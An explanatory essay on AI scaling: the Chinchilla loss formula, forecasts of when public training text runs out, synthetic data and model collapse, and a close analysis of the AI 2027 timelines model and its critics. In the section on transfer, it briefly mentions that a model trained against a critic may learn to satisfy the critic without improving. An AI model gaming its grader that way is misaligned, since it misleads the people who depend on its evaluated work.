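Even unlimited computing power would not make up for a fixed supply of training text, if a formula from DeepMind is right. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to their loss:

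loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even for an ideal model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a company with more compute can enlarge the model, train it on more text, or both.

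Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that each doubling of model size should go with a doubling of the training data. Until then, developers had mostly enlarged their models. Hoffmann's team tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

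The table applies the formula to larger training runs, starting from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Avoidable loss is the part of the loss above 1.69.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Avoidable loss if model and data grow equally | Avoidable loss if only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 10 times | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| 100 times | 0.124 | 0.181 |
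| Unlimited | 0 | 0.163 |

If the dataset stays fixed, unlimited compute removes only a third of the avoidable loss. Using 16 times the compute and four times the data could achieve the same improvement. Past gains from compute came while datasets were also growing, so a forecast that extends those gains assumes the supply of data will keep up.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original experiments well but poorly predicts the loss of much larger models. Developers have also moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, because smaller models cost less to run, developers train them on far more text than the ratio suggests,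 which increases the demand for data.

### Forecasts of when the text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that AI developers would be using the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028.

They estimated that the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on that part several times can make it as useful as up to five times as much data. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would pass 300 trillion in just under four years.

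Demand grows so quickly that even a large error in the estimated stock of text doesn't move the projected date of the shortage very far. Twice as much text would last less than ten months longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private posts and messages could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and they are spread across competing companies. Hiring writers would be too expensive. Ten million people writing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

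The forecast has already been pushed back once. Fortune (2024) reports that the first version, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Researchers then found ways to make better use of the data they had, including training on it more than once. But the shortage would arrive about a year earlier than now forecast if developers trained their largest models at five times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

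### The supply in 2026

On the 2024 trend, the largest datasets would have reached roughly 90 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the dataset sizes for several of their largest recent models. Some leading researchers say that the good public text has already run out. If so, the shortage has not stopped progress. OpenAI's models became much better at predicting unseen code in 2026, although better algorithms, larger models or private data could explain the improvement.

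Text has become harder to get and more expensive. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' web crawlers. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit receives about $60 million a year for access to its discussions. According to industry reports, data accounts for up to 30% of the cost of training some advanced models.

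AI also writes a growing share of the new text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on web pages collected over five years. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, and so did more than a third of the pages known to be newer than ChatGPT. The second figure may not hold for the whole web because, according to Pew, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The rate was only about 1% on university and US government sites, so a company that chooses its sources carefully can avoid much of this text.

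### Getting more from the same text

According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a company with spare compute and no new text can make more passes over the old text, enlarge the model or change the regularization. The standard result on repetition is from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). As summarized in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), it found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains quickly diminish. The forecast for 2028 already assumes that repetition will multiply the usable text by up to five. If demand keeps growing at past rates, it will outgrow a fivefold increase in less than two years.

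Newer methods may get more out of repeated data. After many passes over the same text, a model starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting other text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) delayed this with stronger regularization. It also combined the predictions of several models and trained a single model to imitate the combination. These techniques all date from a time when researchers had little data, and the paper takes their success as a sign that easy gains remain.

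Selecting better text also helps. Villalobos and colleagues expected little benefit from this, because in one experiment they cite, selection helped less than tripling the dataset. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from 2025, in which training repeatedly on filtered text beat training on a dataset ten times as large that included the unfiltered text.

Researchers disagree about whether such improvements can replace new text indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument by Ho, Besiroglu and others that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it makes each token more useful. If that is right, data will not become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who think a lack of high-quality data could hold back capability.

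Datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to the figure Villalobos and colleagues use. If that fall came entirely from needing fewer tokens, better algorithms could roughly replace the growth in text. If only half of it did (on a log scale), each token would become about 1.6 times as useful each year, so effective data would keep growing, but much more slowly than before. Nobody knows the true share, and past improvements came while the supply of text was expanding, so they may not show what algorithms can do with a fixed supply.

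The human brain suggests that learning algorithms could improve a lot. Erdil argues that, with a good enough algorithm, the data a person takes in over a lifetime must be enough to learn any mental task that people can do. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 30 years would read about 4 billion words. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens has about 8 trillion words, or 2,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the brain's efficiency, because the brain also learns from its senses and starts with whatever evolution has built into it. The comparison still shows that much better algorithms are possible, but it gives little indication of when anyone will find them.

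### Training on text that models write

AI models could easily produce enough text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. But model output that nobody checks or selects contains no information about the world that the model had not already learned.

Model collapse is a process in which each new model trains on the output of the last one and the models gradually get worse. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to the danger in *Nature* in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the original data.

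Suppose that 1 in 1,000 documents mentions a rare disease. Each model writes the 1,000 documents used to train its successor, and tends to mention each subject as often as its own training data did. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's documents mentions the disease. If that happens, no later model learns about it. Common subjects take longer to disappear, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

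The disease can vanish only because each batch of documents replaces the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the documents about the disease would then stay in the training set, no matter how much synthetic text was added.

A model can avoid collapse and still gain nothing from synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes later work in which models trained on real data plus a large accumulation of synthetic data did worse than models trained on real data alone, though a small proportion of synthetic data was safe. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence by 2026 that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster,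 but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. The mixture therefore saves compute but doesn't help much with a shortage of real text.

The web is closer to the safe case, because old pages remain alongside new ones. People also select and edit some of the AI text they publish, which can add information. The more likely problem is that a growing share of new pages will contain little that earlier models hadn't already learned.

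### Why self-play worked in Go

Synthetic data is much more useful when something outside the model can check it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The rules determine the winner, so every game ended with an exact training signal and required only the computing power to play. The result gave the program new information about whether its way of playing had worked. Its opponent improved at the same rate, so the games never became too easy to learn from.

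Mathematics and programming offer similar checks. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests, and companies have used the results as rewards in reinforcement learning. Stanford HAI reports that synthetic data is effective in these later stages of training, though it has been less effective in pretraining. But these checks are less complete than the rules of Go, since a program can pass all its tests and still contain an error.

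Only some AI research has this property. The table builds on Cunningham and colleagues' contrast between making a model run faster and designing a new kind of model. The times are rough illustrations.

| Research task | How to check the result | Time per result |
|---|---|---|
| Make existing code run faster | Compare the outputs and measure the running time | Minutes |
| Choose better settings for training a small model | Train the model and measure its loss | Hours |
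| Design a new kind of large model | Train it at full size and compare it with the old kind | Weeks or months |
| Choose a question worth studying | See whether the answer proves useful to other researchers | Months or years |

A quick check can also precisely measure the wrong thing. An AI rewarded for results on small models would learn to find designs that work on small models, but those designs may not be the best ones at full size.

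### Training signals from long tasks

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model around the clock, and each copy takes as long to do a task as a skilled person. The copies can complete 24,000 attempts a day at one-hour tasks, but only 240 at hundred-hour tasks. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the model has 240 successes a day to learn from on the one-hour tasks and only two or three on the hundred-hour tasks. Each result from the longer tasks is also harder to learn from, because a single pass or fail after a hundred hours does not show which of many decisions was the mistake.

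To keep the number of outcomes constant, the company needs twice as many copies every time the tasks double in length. METR's time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, slightly faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which grows 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024, the time horizons have grown 17-fold a year. If models could learn long tasks only by practising tasks of that length, the growth in chips would have been far too slow to support the increase since 2024.

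There are ways to ease this constraint. An AI may work much faster than a person, but it still gets a hundred times fewer outcomes from the longer tasks, and thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week. Developers can reward intermediate steps if they know which ones count as progress. They can also keep raising reinforcement learning's share of compute, but only for a while. After that, continued rapid growth in time horizons would depend heavily on whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

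### Narrow and broad capability

AI research could accelerate even if AI's usefulness elsewhere does not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps produce goods and services. Only narrow capability has to feed back into AI research for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. Much of the work that narrow capability covers is easy to verify, and they note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

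Broad capability may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. A model can practise speeding up code millions of times on a computer, but to learn whether a sales strategy or a treatment plan works, someone has to try it and wait for the result. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from real-world interaction at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world. Wider use of AI would produce more of this data, but it would not shorten the wait for customers to buy things or patients to recover.

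For broad capability to accelerate too, the earlier threshold condition needs an additional term:

total elasticity of algorithmic progress + s > 1

The total elasticity is the strength of the loops that improve algorithms. Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and s is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the total elasticity is 1.1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. But if s is −0.2, each doubling of efficiency reduces pass-through by about 13%. The total elasticity plus s is then 0.9, and broad capability grows more and more slowly even as the algorithms improve faster and faster.

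Cunningham and colleagues think existing evidence suggests that the corresponding term in their calibration is near zero. But they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies heavily on coding and mathematics, so it might not reflect a growing gap between those subjects and the rest of the economy.

### Do skills learned on checkable tasks transfer?

The distinction would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think progress may eventually spill over in this way, and some indirect evidence suggests that it does. A single score predicts most of a model's benchmark results fairly well, which suggests that many abilities improve together. But abilities could also improve together if each new model had more compute and better data for every task, even if no skill carried over from one task to another.

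There is better evidence that different kinds of training data can help one another. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on an even mix of text and another kind of data produced some synergy between the two. They also describe attempts to create training signals where no exact check exists, for example by having one model criticise another's answers. This is cheap and works on almost any subject, but the critic can be wrong, and a model may learn to write answers that satisfy the critic without being better. Villalobos and colleagues consider it unclear whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games will extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

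Other findings suggest that transfer is limited. Progress on WeirdML did not clearly speed up, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did good engineering but failed to turn it into acceptable research. Neither finding isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. A direct test would train only one of two copies of a model on such tasks, then have experts judge both copies on work that no computer can grade.

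If transfer is weak, progress will be fastest where results are quick and easy to check. Erdil recommends forecasting task by task for a similar reason, looking at how much data exists for each task and how hard it is to get a reward signal. With weak transfer, AI companies would see large gains in parts of their own research before most of their customers saw similar gains in their work. Revenue depends mainly on broad capability, so it would grow more slowly than one would expect from the research gains, leaving the companies with less money for the chips that the research needs.

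## How much do forecasts depend on the assumed curve?

Turning these uncertain inputs into a date requires choosing a curve, and that choice can affect the date more than the measurements do. The best-documented case is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the model to predict when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

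### How the AI 2027 model reaches a date

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and ends at the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which is a matter of judgement. Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real tasks, but raised his figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were new to the code.

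The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its recent figure of 3.5. Lifland gave a 45% probability to doublings that all take equally long, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

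T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

The table applies this with T at 4.5 and r at 0.9, counting from April 2025 and taking a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 9.9 | December 2028 | September 2027 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | May 2031 | May 2028 |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | December 2033 | September 2028 |
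| Infinite | no limit | never | January 2029 |

If every doubling takes the same time, Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the target changes the forecast date by almost two and a half years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the disagreement changes the date by eight months, and even a target of 1,200 years is reached only four months after a target of ten years.

Lifland and Jurkovic then add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than they release.

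The last step applies a separate multiplier for AI-assisted research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI was already making algorithmic progress about 10% faster in 2025. Lifland's median guess was that it would be 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. They attributed half of all progress to algorithms and half to compute, so the overall pace would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or almost five times, as fast. Even the version with equal doublings therefore accelerates over time. Lifland's simulations gave a median of August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table, largely because of this multiplier.

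The second version begins with the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. It then adds the estimated time to overcome the difficulties RE-Bench leaves out, such as working in a very large codebase or without tests that show whether the code is right.

### A date that hardly depends on the starting point

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. He mainly objected to the shrinking doublings, whose total length is T/(1 − r), or 45 months with these numbers, whatever the starting horizon and target. When one reader reran the simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

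The result therefore depends heavily on r, but the original model fixed r at 0.9 in every run, with little justification. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, but after only 30 months if each took 15% less.

The data can't determine the value. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell them apart by eye. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other had reached only a few months of work by then. To show how wide the choice was, titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by discounting some of the points, but endorsed none of them.

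| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI-assisted research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Steepening, but never infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

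titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had slowed research down in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster in those years. And the second version described a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that the code never used. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted several of the points. The backwards run had exposed a programming error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic have since estimated the effect of this error at about nine months.

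The group also apologised for a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* curve, which someone had drawn separately instead of generating it from the model. Each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, but a second error made the curve too steep in 2025.

After all the corrections, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of that move had little to do with the shape of the curve. A May 2025 update, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already moved the median to February 2029. The largest change in that update, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. Making the shrinking doublings more likely at long horizons than at short ones added five months, and letting r vary added one.

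The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time. If doublings get shorter as AI becomes more capable, a system that can handle only 15-nanosecond tasks must be on a much slower part of the curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it also means a forecaster must know how far along the curve AI already is, which the data don't show.

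The group agreed that many curves fit the data, but still thought it should have given shrinking doubling times more weight than 45%. It defended publishing the model by arguing that people have to plan around some date, and that a flawed calculation is better than intuition alone. titotal thought that a model without strong theory or validation shouldn't guide important decisions, and that people should choose plans that would still work if they were badly wrong about AI. The group agreed about choosing such plans, but added that they should also work if advanced AI arrives early.

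### The revised model and its successors

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions in December. It uses effective compute to measure the progress needed for each doubling, so doublings take longer if the growth of computing power or research staff slows. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's whole coding staff. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. With Lifland's numbers, the median was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

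The model still includes the shortening parameter, with a median of 0.92. One user of the group's website reported that setting it to 1, so that every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute, moved the automated coder's predicted arrival to 2042. This change would certainly delay the forecast, but it can't account for the whole delay by itself. At 4.5 months each, more than 40 doublings would fit between the end of 2025 and 2042, and Lifland's old target of ten years needed only about 16. Much of the delay probably comes from the slower growth in compute and staff that the model expects. With shrinking doublings, the model would reach the target before that slowdown had much effect.

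The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

By August the group had become dissatisfied with forecasting from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons: nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, and disagreement about shrinking doubling times can lead to vastly different dates. It therefore also uses AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest calculation assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at five months, current uplift at 2 and the uplift from an automated coder at 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19.

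| Basis of the forecast | Doublings needed | Months if all are equal | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Coding uplift, from 2 to 20 | 4.2 | 21 | 18 |

The shape of the curve changes the forecast by only three months because so few doublings remain. The main uncertainty is now the starting value. Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift, 1.04, comes from METR's second trial, and a forecast starting from that value would take about 44 months to reach its endpoint. His doubling time relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, of 4. METR's first trial showed that self-reports can be badly wrong, though if staff exaggerated to the same degree both times, the surveys would be less wrong about the growth in uplift than about its level.

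Kokotajlo found it striking that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the numbers for each, and all three feed into the same larger model. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledges it may have favoured its existing views without noticing.

### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

The horizon data can't settle whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last, so the AI Futures Project relies on two conceptual arguments that it will. One is that a two-year project mostly calls for the same general skills of planning and error correction as a one-year project. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to learn piece by piece.

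titotal asked what this would mean near the end of the curve. With the original numbers, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A person facing a task that long would study, find mentors and become a different sort of worker on the way. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a new round of training with new data and methods, and five weeks leaves little time for one.

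Lifland's own judgement also fits the formula poorly. Before checking what the numbers implied, he expected successive doublings to become substantially easier somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. The formula makes them easier from the start. If he is right about where the change happens, METR's existing tasks are too short to test for it, since the longest take people about 30 hours. In that case, the argument supports an acceleration that begins later than the one in the model.

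The other argument is that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve can't reach in finite time. AI Futures Project at first doubted this but later thought an infinite horizon was likely.

Part of the reason was a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times as fast, and so could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 80% of the time. The 80% figure holds only if the attempts fail independently and the programmers can recognise a success. Recognising success is easy for code with good tests, but much harder for a research programme whose value takes years to judge.

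Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can infer little from that about the next few years. Growth could stay exponential until AI nearly matched people at everything, and only then become faster than exponential. The group accepts that this is conceivable but expects the change to appear earlier.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord has proposed a simple model that points the other way. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its probability of success is then

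2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. With a horizon of one hour, the AI completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 19 minutes.

In this model, a longer task requires no new skills but is harder because there are more chances to fail. Doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate, and an infinite horizon would require a failure rate of zero. Nothing in the model makes later halvings easier than earlier ones.

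If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of about 14, so success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate implies. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data also found that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. This may be because an AI that has got through the first hour has understood the problem and is less likely to fail in the second. Another possible explanation is that some long tasks have no step as hard as those in many short ones.

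This weakens Ord's simple version but doesn't establish that doubling times shrink. Even if the failure rate declines during a task, every AI can still have a finite horizon. For the horizon to become infinite, the rate would have to fall so quickly that an AI that survived the early stages would probably never fail, however long the task. METR's tasks are too short to show whether that happens.

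### Forecasts without acceleration

A forecast that assumes exponential growth can give a date as early as some superexponential forecasts do, if the growth rate is high enough. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031, though nobody should expect such fast growth to last.

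METR's long-run exponential reaches the two targets for a superhuman coder in 2031 and 2035, according to titotal's calculation. The original *AI 2027* model put the median in 2027. Both forecasts start from the same measurements and use the same targets, so they differ mainly in the assumed curve and the extra speed from AI-assisted research.

Forecasts also differ because forecasters disagree about how long it will take to get from benchmark performance to real work. Lifland and Jurkovic asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch to supply their own numbers for the RE-Bench version. Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland. They expected the time-horizon step to take about 13 months, while he expected about 18. But their median estimates for everything else a superhuman coder needs, such as working without feedback and handling huge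 codebases, added up to 62 months, compared with about 25 for his.

Expert surveys give even later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by AI Futures Project, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the year matching a given probability or the probability for a given year. Prediction markets combined at the end of 2025 gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. These groups are forecasting something much broader than coding, and the survey's sensitivity to wording suggests that many respondents had no particular curve in mind. Replacing a superexponential with an exponential would explain a gap of several years, but a gap of decades requires doubt that success on today's tasks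 will carry over to the rest of human work.

Forecasts can also change a great deal when a model's inputs change but its structure stays the same. Davidson's earlier model of AI automation, which includes feedback from AI to research, gave 2040 with his original numbers. Compute and algorithmic progress then grew faster than he expected, and with newer figures for both, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

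### The score by late 2026

Both sides have claimed support from early results. In spring 2025 Kokotajlo said new horizon measurements were consistent with his superexponential prediction, but that it was too early to tell. Nearly a year after METR published its trend, titotal judged that METR's exponential had held up and the *AI 2027* curve had not.

The next table extends three curves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and compares them with later 80% horizons. It leaves out any extra speed from AI-assisted research.

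| | August 2025 (GPT-5) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 26 minutes | 47 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 35 minutes | 88 minutes | 120 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 35 minutes | 105 minutes | 157 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 26 minutes | about 60 minutes | about 180 minutes |

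The slow exponential matched GPT-5 exactly and was still the closest curve for Opus 4.6. Two months later, Mythos Preview was above all three curves and closest to the superexponential. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which makes comparisons with the first column less exact. By April 2026 the fast exponential and the superexponential were only about 30% apart, well within the uncertainty of a single measurement, but they reach Lifland's ten-year target three years apart.

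The most aggressive forecasts have failed. Two of titotal's six curves reached Jurkovic's target in mid-2026, but no superhuman coder existed then, and in August the AI Futures Project still expected even the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, to come later. The slowest exponential has also been a poor forecast since Mythos Preview. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising along the steeper line that began in 2024, which supports neither extreme.

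AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the scenario's pace with that of actual events. In August 2026 it estimated that progress was going 70 to 90% as fast as predicted, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main story of early 2026, but wrongly predicted that China would have merged its leading AI projects by now. It also predicted that the public would care more about AI than one survey showed. The group judged that the leading companies were less secure than it had predicted.

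A measured pace of 75% of a superexponential forecast doesn't show whether progress is superexponential. Suppose progress doubled every six months, while the forecast started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and made each later doubling 10% shorter. After one year, progress would have reached the level the forecast expected in 71% of that time. The figure would fall to 64% after two years and 59% after three. If progress instead followed the forecast's curve at three-quarters of its speed, the figure would stay at 75%. A series of grades could therefore distinguish the two, if the group used the same measures each time. In August it dropped some old predictions and revised its estimate of how much AI had been helping research when the scenario began, so its grades are not yet a consistent series.
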